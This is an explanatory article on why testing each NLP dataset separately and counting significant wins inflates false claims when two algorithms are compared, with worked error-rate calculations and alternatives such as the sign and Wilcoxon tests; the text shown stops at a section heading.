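# Why testing each dataset separately inflates false claims when two NLP algorithms are compared

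## Testing one dataset and counting the significant wins

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science concerned with programs that handle human language, such as translators and chatbots. In much NLP research, researchers run a new algorithm and an older one on several collections of text, then apply a statistical significance test to each collection to check whether the new algorithm's lead is more than luck. Some then count the significant wins and report, say, that the new algorithm is significantly better on 8 of 12 collections. Each test has a small, known chance of a false alarm, but the procedure doesn't limit the chance that at least one of the eight wins is a false alarm, and that chance grows with the number of collections.

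An algorithm here can be a parser, a translation system or a language model, and the same language model trained in two different ways counts as two algorithms. A is the new algorithm, and B is the one it is compared with. A dataset is a collection of test items, such as sentences, questions or pairs of words, usually with the correct answers attached. An evaluation measure turns an algorithm's output on a dataset into one number. Accuracy, for instance, is the share of items the algorithm gets right. BLEU, a standard measure in machine translation, scores how much the word sequences in a machine's translation overlap with those in a human one.

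### One dataset, one test

Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2018), in *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing*, write the difference between the algorithms on a dataset X as

δ(X) = M(A, X) − M(B, X),

where M is the evaluation measure and higher values are better. If δ(X) is above zero, A did better on those items, and nobody needs statistics to see it. The doubt is whether A would also do better on other text of the same kind. A dataset is only a sample, and an algorithm that is no better can still come out ahead on a lucky one.

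The null hypothesis is that A is no better than B on text of this kind. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable to A as the one observed, assuming the null hypothesis is true. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Before looking at the results, the researcher fixes a significance level, alpha, usually 0.05. If the p-value is at or below alpha, the result counts as significant and the researcher declares A better.

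Salzberg (1997), in *On Comparing Classifiers*, gave an example that needs nothing more than coin tosses. Two algorithms answer the same test items, and each answer is right or wrong. Items that both get right, or both get wrong, favour neither algorithm, so the test leaves them out. Suppose that 50 items remain, and that A is right on 35 of them and B on the other 15. If the algorithms are equally good, each of the 50 is as likely to go to A as to B. The p-value is then the probability of at least 35 heads in 50 tosses of a fair coin:

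P(S ≥ 35) = (C(50, 35) + C(50, 36) + … + C(50, 50)) / 2⁵⁰

= 3,715,721,875,476 / 1,125,899,906,842,624 ≈ 0.0033

Here S is the number of disputed items that A gets right, and C(50, s) is the number of ways to pick s items out of 50. Salzberg printed 0.0032, which is slightly low, but either figure is far below 0.05. If A had got 30 of the 50 items right instead of 35, the p-value would be 0.101 and the win would not be significant. The null hypothesis also includes the case where B is better, but 35 wins for A would then be even less likely, so the fair coin gives the largest p-value under the null hypothesis. The calculation assumes that the items are independent. Statisticians call this test the sign test or, for right-or-wrong answers, the exact form of McNemar's test.

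This test is one-sided because only results in A's favour count as evidence. In a two-sided test, 35 wins for B would be just as extreme as 35 for A, so the p-value doubles to 0.0066 (Salzberg gives 0.0064). The result is significant either way. If A had won 32 of the 50 items, the one-sided p-value would be 0.032 and the two-sided one 0.065, so the win would be significant only in the one-sided test.

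A test can fail in two ways. A false positive, or type I error, is a declared difference that does not exist, and a false positive in A's favour is a false win. With 50 disputed items and a one-sided test at 0.05, A needs 32 of them. An algorithm no better than B gets that many at most 3.2% of the time, which is inside the promised 5%. (The limit cannot be hit exactly, since items come in whole numbers; accepting 31 would raise the rate to 5.9%.)

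A type II error occurs when a difference exists but the result is not significant. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference, and it depends heavily on the size of the dataset. Suppose that A is better and wins 60% of the disputed items in the long run. With 50 disputed items, it reaches the 32 wins required for significance only about 34% of the time. With 500, the chance of a significant result is above 99%. So two algorithms may differ even when a dataset shows no significant win, because the dataset may be too small to detect the difference.

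For BLEU and similar scores, which are not simple counts of right and wrong answers and whose distribution researchers do not know in advance, Dror and colleagues recommend tests that resample the data, unless the dataset is too large for the computation. In one such test, the paired bootstrap, the researcher draws items at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, recomputes the difference between A and B on the drawn items, and does this thousands of times. In a common version, the one-sided p-value is roughly the share of draws in which A no longer leads. Whichever test researchers choose, they use only its p-value to count the significant wins.

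### From one dataset to a count

NLP researchers have good reasons to use more than one dataset. There are thousands of languages, and within each, legal prose, news and online chat differ in vocabulary and grammar. An algorithm that parses financial news well may do badly on other kinds of text or in other languages. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, describe how researchers came to use more datasets. They mostly evaluated the well-known English parsers of around 2000 on a single source, articles from the Wall Street Journal. A few years later, parsers in shared competitions were expected to handle 19 languages. Translation researchers had a corpus of 21 European languages, and the main translation workshop in 2017 offered 7 language pairs for news and 14 for biomedical text. Cheap crowdsourced annotation led to more datasets,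 especially for judging how similar two words are in meaning.

The usual way to present all this is a table with a row or column for each dataset and a star, or bold type, beside each score that is significantly better. Researchers who sum the table up in a sentence write that A wins on m of N datasets. In symbols, let N be the number of datasets and let p₁, …, p_N be the p-values from the N per-dataset tests. The significant-win count is

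m = the number of datasets i for which pᵢ ≤ α.

Each dataset is tested at the same alpha as if it were the only one. Readers naturally take m, the number of significant wins, as an estimate of k, the number of datasets on which A is truly better. False wins can make m larger than k, and missed differences can make it smaller.

A recent paper on African languages shows the whole procedure. Uemura, Zhang and Adelani (2025), in *AfriMTEB and AfriE5*, adapted an existing embedding model, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared the adapted model (A) with the original (B) on 12 tasks in up to nine languages. For each task they ran a one-sided paired bootstrap with 10,000 resamples, drawing languages where the usual bootstrap draws single test items. They report these results:

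| Task | Mean difference (points) | One-sided p-value | Significant at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfriXNLI (logical inference) | +4.50 | < 0.001 | yes |
| SIB-200, 14 classes (topic) | +4.16 | < 0.001 | yes |
| AfriSenti (sentiment) | +3.74 | < 0.001 | yes |
| Belebele (passage retrieval) | +2.00 | < 0.001 | yes |
| SIB-200 (topic clustering) | +1.76 | < 0.001 | yes |
| Emotion analysis | +1.28 | 0.004 | yes |
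| SIB-200 (topic) | +0.84 | 0.004 | yes |
| News (topic) | +0.64 | 0.035 | yes |
| NTREX (matching translations) | +0.53 | 0.109 | no |
| AfriHate (hate speech) | +0.17 | 0.390 | no |
| Injongo (user's intent) | −0.04 | 0.540 | no |
| Flores (matching translations) | −0.17 | 0.998 | no |

Uemura and colleagues report 9 significant wins out of 12 in the text, but their p-values give 8. They describe no correction for the number of tests.

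Two of the rows depend on the choice of a one-sided test. On the news task, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.06 to +1.30. Because it includes zero, a two-sided test would not have produced a win there, and the count would have been 7. On Flores, the confidence interval lies wholly below zero, so the p-value of 0.998 does not mean there is no evidence of a difference. A one-sided test in the opposite direction would have given a p-value of about 0.002, a significant win for the older model, but a count of A's wins leaves that result out.

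A simpler count, the win rate, leaves out the tests. Oh (2026), in *Position*, defines it as the share of datasets on which A has the better score, and treats a rate of 60% or less as a warning that a claim of superiority is fragile. In the table above, A has the better score on 10 of 12 tasks, a win rate of 83%, but only 8 significant wins. Readers can easily confuse the two counts because "wins on 10 of 12" and "wins on 8 of 12" look alike. Dror and colleagues regard both as statistically invalid answers to the question of how many datasets A is better on. They also suspect that NLP researchers recognise the flaw in counting better scores but not in counting significant wins, since the latter at least involves a test.

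### How common the practice is

This practice predates modern NLP. In 1997, Salzberg described it as common in machine learning to compare classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) on various public datasets and present every statistically significant difference as evidence.

In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) objected to counting only the significant wins. Demšar went through five years of papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning and kept those that compared at least two classifiers on some performance score.

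| Year | Relevant papers | Counted wins without a test | Counted significant wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 19 | 5% | 16% |
| 2000 | 45 | 4% | 4% |
| 2001 | 25 | 0% | 8% |
| 2002 | 31 | 6% | 16% |
| 2003 | 54 | 9% | 6% |

The percentages imply that about 15 of the 174 papers counted significant wins, which was more common in those years than counting raw wins. Demšar warns that some papers describe their methods too vaguely to classify with confidence. Only a few papers a year corrected for the number of tests.

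The evidence for NLP is less direct. Dror and colleagues wrote in 2017 that most experimental NLP papers report significance dataset by dataset, but their own survey a year later does not support this. They read the long papers from the 2017 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's leading conference, and found that 63 of the 180 experimental papers reported a significance test. Of those 63, 21 did not name the test, and 6 of the other 42 used an unsuitable one.

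The same survey found that 110 of the papers used multiple datasets and only 3 corrected for it, a result that is often repeated. But only 63 papers tested anything, so at least 47 of the 110 ran no test and had nothing to correct. The published totals show only that at most 60 papers ran tests on several datasets without a correction. In the association's journal, where reviewing is presumably stricter, 18 of 33 experimental papers reported tests, and 4 of the 19 that needed a correction made one. The survey did not count how many papers stated the number of datasets with significant results, so there is no NLP counterpart to Demšar's column.

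Other surveys confirm that many NLP researchers skip testing. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021) covers 769 papers, and the share that tested for significance never exceeded 65% in any year. The share peaked in 2011, and *Tacet* (2026) notes a sharp fall in the same data from 2016 on. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models (a benchmark is a dataset, or a set of datasets, that many researchers use to compare results). Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Papers that skip testing avoid uncorrected counts of significant wins, but they also don't test whether chance could explain their results.

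Corrections for multiple testing are more common elsewhere in machine learning. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a survey of work on a technique for datasets in which one category is rare, lists 52 studies with a significance test. Of these, 27 apply a correction and 19 run only uncorrected pairwise tests. The multiple tests there come from comparing several rival methods, a median of six in the uncorrected studies, so the figures do not apply directly to comparisons of two algorithms on many datasets.

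Methodologists seem to have moved on to other problems. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, classified 257 papers about evaluation, most of them from NLP, by the concerns they raise. None of the 80 papers from 2022 to 2024 fell into the category for the reliability of statistical tests, which includes uncorrected multiple comparisons. However, the author checklists for ACL and for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, each contain an item that touches on statistical reliability.

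The star convention is in everyday use. *SCURank* (2026), on choosing among candidate summaries, uses an asterisk to mark each result with a two-sided bootstrap p-value below 0.05. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) is closer to Salzberg's example because it uses the same one-sided exact McNemar test. The researchers trained seven language models to notice and repair their own mistakes in mathematics, using two versions of the training, and compared each version with an earlier training method. They tested significance on two benchmarks, of 5,000 and 1,319 questions, but not on two smaller ones, of 385 and 272 questions, because they judged that the power would be too low.

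That leaves 14 comparisons for each version, seven models on two benchmarks. In the text, the researchers report only raw wins over the earlier method, 11 for one version and 12 for the other. Readers have to count the stars in the results table to find that 6 and 9 of those wins, respectively, were significant.

Few researchers tell readers what their significance marks don't account for. *DUET* (2026), a paper on splitting text in low-resource languages into units, is an exception. It explains in the caption of its table of tests that bold type means a nominal one-sided p-value of at most 0.05, uncorrected for multiple comparisons.

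## How the chance of a false claim grows with the number of datasets

The 5% limit behind each star in a results table applies only to that star's row. To find the risk for the whole table, suppose that A is better on none of the N datasets (the global null), so that every significant win is a false win. Suppose also that the tests are independent, so that the result on one dataset does not change the chances on any other.

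### From one dataset to N

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false win among all the datasets tested. It is easiest to start from the opposite event, a table with no false win at all. On a single dataset, a test at level α produces a false win with probability α and avoids one with probability 1 − α. Because the tests are independent, these probabilities multiply:

One dataset: 1 − α = 0.95

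Two datasets: (1 − α) × (1 − α) = 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025

N datasets: (1 − α)^N

Either the table has no false win or it has at least one, so

family-wise error rate = 1 − (1 − α)^N.

Two tests give a 9.75% chance of at least one false claim, not 10%, because adding 5% to 5% double-counts the 0.25% of cases in which both tests give a false positive. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2008), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, do the same calculation for a programme for premature babies at eight sites. If the programme had no effect at any site, testing each site separately would give a 34% chance of at least one false alarm.

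At a significance level of 0.05 the formula gives these values:

| Datasets (N) | Chance of at least one false win | Expected number of false wins (N × α) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.25 |
| 7 | 30% | 0.35 |
| 12 | 46% | 0.60 |
| 23 | 69% | 1.15 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5.00 |

The rows for 7, 12 and 23 datasets reflect realistic numbers for NLP. Dror and colleagues reanalysed comparisons of parsers on 7 genres of English, word representations on 12 sets of word pairs, and programs that label parts of speech in 23 languages. The chance of a false win passes one half at 14 datasets, where it is 51%. At a stricter significance level of 0.01, it still passes one half, but not until 69 datasets.

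With only a few datasets, the two right-hand columns nearly agree because more than one false win is rare. As N grows, the chance of at least one false win levels off near 100%, while the expected number keeps rising in proportion to N. With 100 datasets, at least one false win is close to certain, so the expected number, five, is more useful. Overlap between datasets makes the middle column inaccurate but doesn't affect the expected number.

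The table assumes that each test rejects a true null hypothesis exactly 5% of the time, but some tests do so less often. In the earlier example with 50 disputed items, an algorithm no better than B wins significantly at most 3.2% of the time. Over 23 such datasets, the chance of a false win is then at most 53%, instead of 69%. Real differences between the algorithms also lower the risk, because a win for A cannot be false on a dataset where A is better.

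### Salzberg's 154 comparisons

Salzberg applied the formula to an unpublished machine-learning study whose size was, by his account, nothing unusual in 1997. The researchers had run 14 variations of several classification algorithms on 11 datasets and compared every result with that of a default classifier. This made 14 × 11 = 154 comparisons, and they called a difference significant if a two-sided test gave a p-value below 0.05. If none of the variations differed from the default, the expected number of significant results would be

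154 × 0.05 = 7.7,

and the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.95^154 = 0.9996.

Salzberg points out that the 99.96% applies only if no true differences exist. It is therefore not the probability that the study reached a wrong conclusion. He also calls the argument very rough, because many of the 154 tests used the same test data and so were not independent. Since the tests were two-sided, the 7.7 false positives include results in which the default classifier did better. About half of them, 3.9, would be false wins for the new variations.

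The number of tests can grow faster than the number of datasets. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that if K models all answer the same questions, a paired test for every two models requires K(K − 1)/2 tests. Ten models need 45 tests, and if the models were equally good and the tests independent, the chance of at least one false difference would be 90%. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) raises the same problem for 40 pairs of models from a leaderboard, where the same calculation gives 87%. Both percentages are rough because tests of pairs that share a model or a set of questions are not independent.

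### How many wins luck alone explains

A paper seldom reports just one significant win, so a reader may want to know how many wins luck could produce. Let V be the number of false wins. Under the global null, with independent tests, V behaves like the number of heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads 5% of the time. Its distribution is the binomial:

P(V = v) = C(N, v) × α^v × (1 − α)^(N − v)

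C(N, v) is the number of ways to choose v datasets out of N. For 20 datasets, the formula gives a 35.8% chance of no false wins, 37.7% of exactly one and 18.9% of exactly two. The chance of three or more is 7.5%, which includes a 1.6% chance of four or more.

If A wins significantly on 3 of 20 datasets, luck is still a plausible explanation, because an algorithm with no advantage on any dataset would do at least as well in about one paper out of 13. Luck is a less plausible explanation for four wins.

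John Tukey made this argument in a 1953 monograph on multiple comparisons. *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Multiple Comparisons* (Benjamini and Braun, 2002) retells his example, in which a researcher runs 250 independent tests at the 0.05 level and gets 18 significant results. Luck alone would produce 12.5 on average, so Tukey was not impressed by 18. The binomial distribution supports this view, giving a 7.9% chance of 18 or more and a 4.7% chance of 19 or more.

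The next table gives, for several numbers of datasets, the smallest count that luck alone reaches at most 5% of the time.

| Datasets | Smallest surprising count | Chance of that many or more under the global null |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 7 | 2 | 4.4% |
| 12 | 3 | 2.0% |
| 20 | 4 | 1.6% |
| 23 | 4 | 2.6% |
| 100 | 10 | 2.8% |
| 250 | 19 | 4.7% |

A count at or above these values is evidence against the global null, and so evidence that A is better on at least one dataset. This is much weaker than the claim that A is better on every dataset with a star. In the example of 4 wins out of 20, suppose that A is truly better on one dataset and certain to win there. The other 19 datasets then produce three or more false wins 6.7% of the time. It is therefore still fairly plausible that A is better on only one dataset, even though the result makes it hard to believe that A is better on none.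 The count also doesn't show which of the four wins would be the real one.

Even when the number of significant wins is far above the threshold, any single win may still be false. The adapted African-language model in the previous section had 8 significant wins on 12 tasks. If the tasks were independent, luck alone would produce 8 or more in about one in 60 million such tables. Three of the tasks come from the same dataset, so the true probability is surely higher. A reader can reject the global null for this table and still doubt the win on news topics, where the p-value was 0.035.

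In a larger example, Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016, *Time for a Change*) compared two classifiers on 54 datasets with two-sided tests. They found significant differences on 19, where luck alone would produce 2.7 on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of getting 19 or more by luck would be below one in 100 billion. But 4 of the 19 p-values lie between 0.01 and 0.05, where luck alone would put about two. The individual p-values help to tell the doubtful results from the solid ones, and a researcher who reports only "19 of 54" omits this information. Benavoli and colleagues warn that such tests are valid only one at a time, and that anyone who combines them needs a correction or a single overall test.

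### A simulation with no real differences

Dror and colleagues used a simulation to check the method of simply counting significant wins. They assumed 100 independent datasets on which A and B are equally good. When a null hypothesis of exact equality is true, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so they needed no algorithms or text. In each of 1,000 runs, they drew 100 random numbers between 0 and 1 and treated them as p-values. Because A was not better on any dataset, any count above zero was too high.

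They report that the plain count was too high with probability 0.963. They also tried two corrected counts, one using the Bonferroni method and the other using the Fisher method. Each is a lower bound on the number of datasets where A is better, designed to be too high at most 5% of the time. They report that the Bonferroni count was too high with probability 0.001 and the Fisher count with probability 0.021.

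The figure for the plain count does not match the formula. For 100 independent tests the exact chance of at least one false win is 0.994, a value that Dror and colleagues print elsewhere in the same paper. A thousand runs should contain about 994 with a false win, give or take a few, so a shortfall of 31 is too large for random variation. To three decimal places, 0.963 is the exact chance of two or more false wins:

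1 − 0.95^100 − 100 × 0.05 × 0.95^99 = 1 − 0.0059 − 0.0312 = 0.9629

The Bonferroni count shows a similar discrepancy. It exceeds zero whenever the smallest of the 100 p-values is at most 0.0005, and the exact chance of that is 0.049. The reported value is 0.001, which matches the chance that the count is two or more. With either set of figures, the plain count is almost always too high, while the corrected counts are too high no more than 5% of the time.

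### If no two algorithms are exactly equal

The simulation made A and B exactly equal, but several statisticians object that this never happens. Benavoli and colleagues write that no two classifiers have perfectly equal accuracy, so a researcher who rejects the hypothesis of equality learns nothing new. They add that anyone with enough data can reject it, however trivial the difference. On their hepatitis dataset, one of 54, the p-value fell from 0.077 with 15 accuracy measurements to 0.048 with all 100, although the difference in accuracy was below one percentage point. Gelman and colleagues say they rarely worry about false positives, for the same reason. If the null hypothesis is never true, it seems that nobody can wrongly reject it, and the table of family-wise error rates would describe an impossible case.

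This objection works against a null hypothesis of exact equality, but the null hypothesis here is that A is no better than B, which is also true whenever B is even slightly better. Suppose B leads by a hundredth of a percentage point on each of 23 datasets. The algorithms differ on every dataset, yet every significant win for A is false. With a lead that small, a one-sided test at 0.05 still declares A better almost 5% of the time, so the family-wise error rate stays just under 69%.

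A researcher who keeps adding test items will eventually reject the hypothesis that algorithms A and B perform exactly equally well, but if B is better, more items make a significant win for A less likely.

Many researchers run two-sided tests, though, and there the objection has some force. A two-sided test takes exact equality as its null hypothesis. When the result is significant, the researcher declares the higher-scoring algorithm the winner. Tukey (1991) discussed the purpose of such comparisons in *The Philosophy of Multiple Comparisons*. As Benjamini and Braun explain, he agreed that the null hypothesis never holds exactly, but he kept the significance test and used it to ask whether the data reveal the direction of the difference. The possible answers are "up", "down" and "uncertain", so the only error is to name the wrong direction.

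Replication Index's *Tukey 1991 explains Null-Hypothesis Testing in 8 Paragraphs* describes a two-sided test as two one-sided tests in opposite directions, each with half of alpha. So if the true difference is tiny, a two-sided test at 0.05 gives a significant result in the right direction slightly more than 2.5% of the time and in the wrong direction slightly less than 2.5%. Tukey therefore called the usual 5% a 2.5% directional error, and was content with an overall level of 10%.

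Statisticians call a significant result in the wrong direction a type S error (S for sign) or a type III error. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) explain in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* why these errors occur mostly in experiments with low power. When the true difference is small compared with the chance variation between samples, only an unusually large observed difference reaches significance. Most of that difference is due to chance, which is nearly as likely to favour the worse algorithm as the better one.

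The next table shows how quickly the risk falls as the true lead grows. It gives the lead in standard errors. One standard error is the typical amount the measured difference varies between samples of text. The calculation assumes that this variation is normally distributed and that the tests are independent and two-sided at 0.05.

| True lead (standard errors) | Right winner declared | Wrong winner declared | At least one wrong winner in 23 datasets |
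|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 3.1% | 2.0% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 7.2% | 0.7% | 15% |
| 1 | 17% | 0.15% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 52% | 0.004% | 0.1% |

The 44% in the top row is 1 − 0.975^23, the original formula with alpha halved. If B has the tiny lead on all 23 datasets, 44% is the chance of at least one false win for A. If B leads on only 12 of them and A on the other 11, that chance drops to 26%. The chance of naming a wrong winner on at least one dataset is still 44%, but the wrong winner can now be either A or B.

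Sign errors are therefore a serious risk only when true leads are well below one standard error. Some NLP comparisons may come close to that. Card and colleagues looked at MRPC, a dataset of 1,725 sentence pairs on which models judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Papers that claimed an improvement on it reported 0.63 percentage points on average. A comparison would need a true improvement of about 1.62 points, or roughly 2.8 standard errors, to have 80% power, so the average claimed improvement was only about one standard error. True improvements may be even smaller, since significant results from low-powered experiments tend to exaggerate the difference.

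*Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* (2019) measured such errors directly for search systems. The researchers used a statistical model, fitted to the scores of real systems, to generate scores on any number of new search topics. They fixed the true difference between two simulated systems in advance, so they knew which was better. With a true difference of 0.01 in average precision (a score for ranked search results that runs from 0 to 1) and 50 topics, a two-sided t-test was significant in 9.47% of comparisons and favoured the worse system in 0.69%.

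That is close to the row for half a standard error in the table above. For 23 independent datasets with differences of this kind, the chance of at least one wrong winner would be about 15%.

Only 0.69% of tests gave a significant result that favoured the wrong system, but the error rate is higher for a reader who sees only the significant results. Those made up 9.47% of tests, so 7.3% of them favoured the wrong system. For another score, the share of relevant documents among the top ten, the figure was 7.2%. So when differences are this small, about one significant result in 14 favours the wrong system.

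Gelman and colleagues are more concerned about sign errors (type S errors) than ordinary false positives. Rather than correct for the number of tests, they prefer to fit a single statistical model to all the groups, which pulls the separate estimates towards one another and so makes confident claims rarer. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* questions the concept of a type S error, which it describes as a response to the implausibility of a difference of exactly zero. It recommends testing against a minimum effect instead, while limiting ordinary false positives.

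In an NLP comparison, the null hypothesis could then be that A's lead is at most one percentage point, which can easily be true of two unequal algorithms. If A's true lead is exactly one point on each of 23 datasets, a one-sided test at the 0.05 level wrongly shows a larger lead on 5% of them on average, and the chance of at least one false claim is again 69%.

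## Why the count can be too high or too low

Most of the calculations so far assumed that A is better on none of the N datasets. In practice, A is usually truly better on some number k of them. False wins can then come only from the other N − k datasets, and the tests may miss some of the k real differences.

A researcher might report that A is significantly better on 5 of 20 datasets and put a star beside those five. That count can be above or below k, the true number of datasets on which A is better. Even if the count is right, A may be no better on one of the starred datasets. Dror and colleagues therefore treat counting the datasets and identifying them as separate questions.

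If the count exceeds k, at least one win is false, because there are only k true wins. But a count of k or less can also include a false win if the tests missed a real difference on another dataset.

### Twenty datasets, five real differences

Suppose that A is better on 5 of 20 datasets and exactly as good as B on the other 15. The tests are independent, with a significance level of 0.05, and on the five datasets they have a power of 0.8, which many researchers treat as the minimum for a good experiment. Then

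expected true wins = 5 × 0.8 = 4

expected false wins = 15 × 0.05 = 0.75

The expected count is 4.75, so the count is nearly right on average. At a power of 0.85 it would be exactly right on average, because an expected 0.75 missed wins would offset the expected 0.75 false ones.

Single tables are much less reliable than the average. The chance of at least one false win is 1 − 0.95^15, or 54%. To find the chance that the count exceeds 5, let T be the number of true wins and V the number of false ones. The count is too high if T is 5 and V is at least 1, if T is 4 and V is at least 2, and so on:

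P(T + V > 5) = 0.328 × 0.537 + 0.410 × 0.171 + 0.205 × 0.036 + … ≈ 0.254

The next table gives the results for this case and for a power of 0.3.

| | Power 0.8 | Power 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected true wins | 4 | 1.5 |
| Expected false wins | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| At least one false win | 54% | 54% |
| Count above 5 | 25% | 1% |
| Count exactly 5 | 33% | 4% |
| Count exactly 5 and every name right | 15% | 0.1% |
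| Count below 5 | 42% | 95% |

At a power of 0.8, the count is exactly right in a third of tables, but in more than half of those, at least one dataset is wrongly counted as a win. In a typical case, A is better on five datasets, and the tests detect four of them, miss the fifth and report one false win. Someone who later learned only the true number would think the result was perfect, because the count is also five.

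At a power of 0.3, the count almost never exceeds 5, the number of real differences, so a researcher could fairly defend it as an underestimate. But the list of datasets counted as wins is just as likely to include a false one, because power has no effect on the 15 datasets where A and B are equal. Higher power makes overcounting more common. If the tests detected every real difference, any false win would push the count above 5, and this would happen 54% of the time.

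### The share of wins that are false

At a power of 0.3, 1.5 of the expected 2.25 wins are true and 0.75 are false, so a third are false. At a power of 0.8, the false share is 0.75 / 4.75, or 16%.

The false discovery rate is a slightly different average. Imagine repeating the whole 20-dataset experiment many times. For each repetition, divide the number of false wins by the number of wins, and enter zero if there are no wins. The false discovery rate is the average of these shares. It comes to 14% at a power of 0.8 and 29% at a power of 0.3. (In the second case about 8% of the tables have no wins at all, which pulls the average down.)

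If A is better on none of the datasets, every win is false. The share of wins that are false is then one in any table with a win and zero in any table without one, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. The two rates differ when A is better on some of the datasets. Here the chance of at least one false win is 54% whether the power is 0.3 or 0.8, while the false discovery rate at 0.8 is half what it is at 0.3. The family-wise error rate matters more if wrongly naming even one dataset would do harm, and the false discovery rate matters more if a few wrong names among many would be tolerable.

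The false discovery rate can't be calculated from a results table because it depends on k and the power, which are both unknown. With 20 datasets and a power of 0.3, 60% of the expected wins are false if A is better on two datasets, but 14% are false if A is better on ten.

### What a count of significant wins throws away

Significance tests cannot distinguish random differences from real ones. A lead with a p-value of 0.06 may well be real, and one with a p-value of 0.04 may be luck. Researchers who count only significant wins do so to be careful, reasoning, as Demšar puts it, that "some wins and losses are random and these should not count". He replies that this would be valid only if tests could make that distinction.

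Demšar gives an extreme case in which the count is too low. Suppose A scores higher than B on each of 1,000 datasets, but never significantly. Luck could explain any one of these leads, and the significant-win count is zero. But if each algorithm were equally likely to lead on each dataset, the chance of A leading on all 1,000 would be 1 in 2^1000, or about 1 in 10^301. Demšar concludes that leaving out the non-significant wins makes a comparison less reliable, because it draws an arbitrary line at 0.05 between the results that count and those that don't.

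The case could hardly arise in practice, since 1,000 independent tests of two equal algorithms would produce about 50 false wins, and a small real advantage would produce more. But milder versions occur. In one comparison that Dror and colleagues reanalysed, a parser called Mate scored higher than another, Redshift, on all seven genres of English. Only two of the leads were significant, and the other five had p-values between 0.08 and 0.17. A researcher who reports "2 of 7" leaves out that, if the parsers were equal, Mate would lead on all seven genres only once in 128 times.

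For a more typical case, suppose that A is better on all 20 datasets, with a true lead of one standard error on each. A one-sided test detects a lead of this size 26% of the time, so the researcher will count about five significant wins when the true number is 20. The raw scores contain much more evidence, because A has the higher score on about 17 of the datasets.

### Treating the datasets as the sample

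Demšar instead proposes running one test on the whole table, with each dataset as a single observation. The sample size is then the number of datasets, however many items each contains. This requires a reliable score for each algorithm on each dataset, but no per-dataset test.

The simplest such test is the sign test from Salzberg's example, with datasets in place of test items. With 20 datasets, A needs at least 15 wins for a significant one-sided result at the 0.05 level. In the example where A leads by one standard error on every dataset, it reaches 15 wins 92% of the time. The test needs at least five datasets, because winning all four out of four gives a p-value of 0.0625.

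Demšar prefers the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which also takes account of the size of the differences. The worked example compares two versions of C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, on 14 datasets. One version uses a fixed value for a setting called m, and the other tunes m on the training data. The score is AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The researcher first ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and gives equal differences the average of their ranks:

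| Dataset | Tuned minus fixed | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 0.000 | 1.5 |
| Mushroom | 0.000 | 1.5 |
| Adult | +0.005 | 3.5 |
| Iris | −0.005 | 3.5 |
| Ionosphere | +0.006 | 5 |
| Liver disorders | +0.007 | 6 |
| Breast cancer | −0.008 | 7 |
| Voting | +0.009 | 8 |
| Breast cancer Wisconsin | +0.017 | 9 |
| Wine | +0.021 | 10 |
| Primary tumor | +0.022 | 11 |
| Cmc | +0.033 | 12 |
| Rheum | +0.047 | 13 |
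| Lymphography | +0.063 | 14 |

We then add up the ranks for each version, splitting those of the two ties evenly. The tuned version gets 93. The fixed version gets only 12, because it won just twice, both times by a small margin. With 14 datasets, the difference is significant in a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, since the smaller sum is below the cutoff of 21.

The sign test gives a weaker result on the same table. The tuned version won 10 datasets, lost 2 and tied 2, or 11 wins out of 14 with the ties split evenly. Demšar reports this as significant in a two-sided test, but the exact p-value is 0.057 two-sided and 0.029 one-sided.

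The Wilcoxon test has more power here because it gives a lead of 0.063 more weight than one of 0.005. That makes sense only if the differences are comparable across datasets. A researcher who measures accuracy on some datasets and BLEU on others can't sensibly rank the differences, but can still use the sign test. Demšar advises against the more familiar t-test on the average difference because one extreme dataset can dominate that average. With fewer than about 30 datasets, the t-test also requires normally distributed differences, which a researcher cannot confirm from so few.

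Both tests address whether A tends to beat B across datasets of this kind. Generalising this way means treating the datasets as independent draws from a larger population, but NLP researchers rarely choose languages or benchmarks at random. Dror and colleagues interpret the tests more modestly, as evidence that A is better on at least one dataset. They consider this the right thing to test when the datasets are similar enough to merge into one, but not when they come from different languages or domains.

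On either reading, a significant result doesn't identify any dataset on which A is better. In the C4.5 example, the fixed version's lead on breast cancer could be real or random, and the Wilcoxon test can't be used to determine which. The same is true of the tuned version's lead on lymphography, even though it is the largest in the table.

The sign test can also miss an advantage confined to a few datasets. In the earlier example, where A is better on 5 of 20 datasets and the tests have a power of 0.8, A will almost always lead on those five and will lead on about half of the rest. A therefore wins on 12 or 13 datasets on average and reaches the required 15 only about 15% of the time. Per-dataset tests detect a large advantage on a few datasets more easily than the sign test does, but they are more likely to miss a small advantage on every dataset.

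### How much power NLP experiments have

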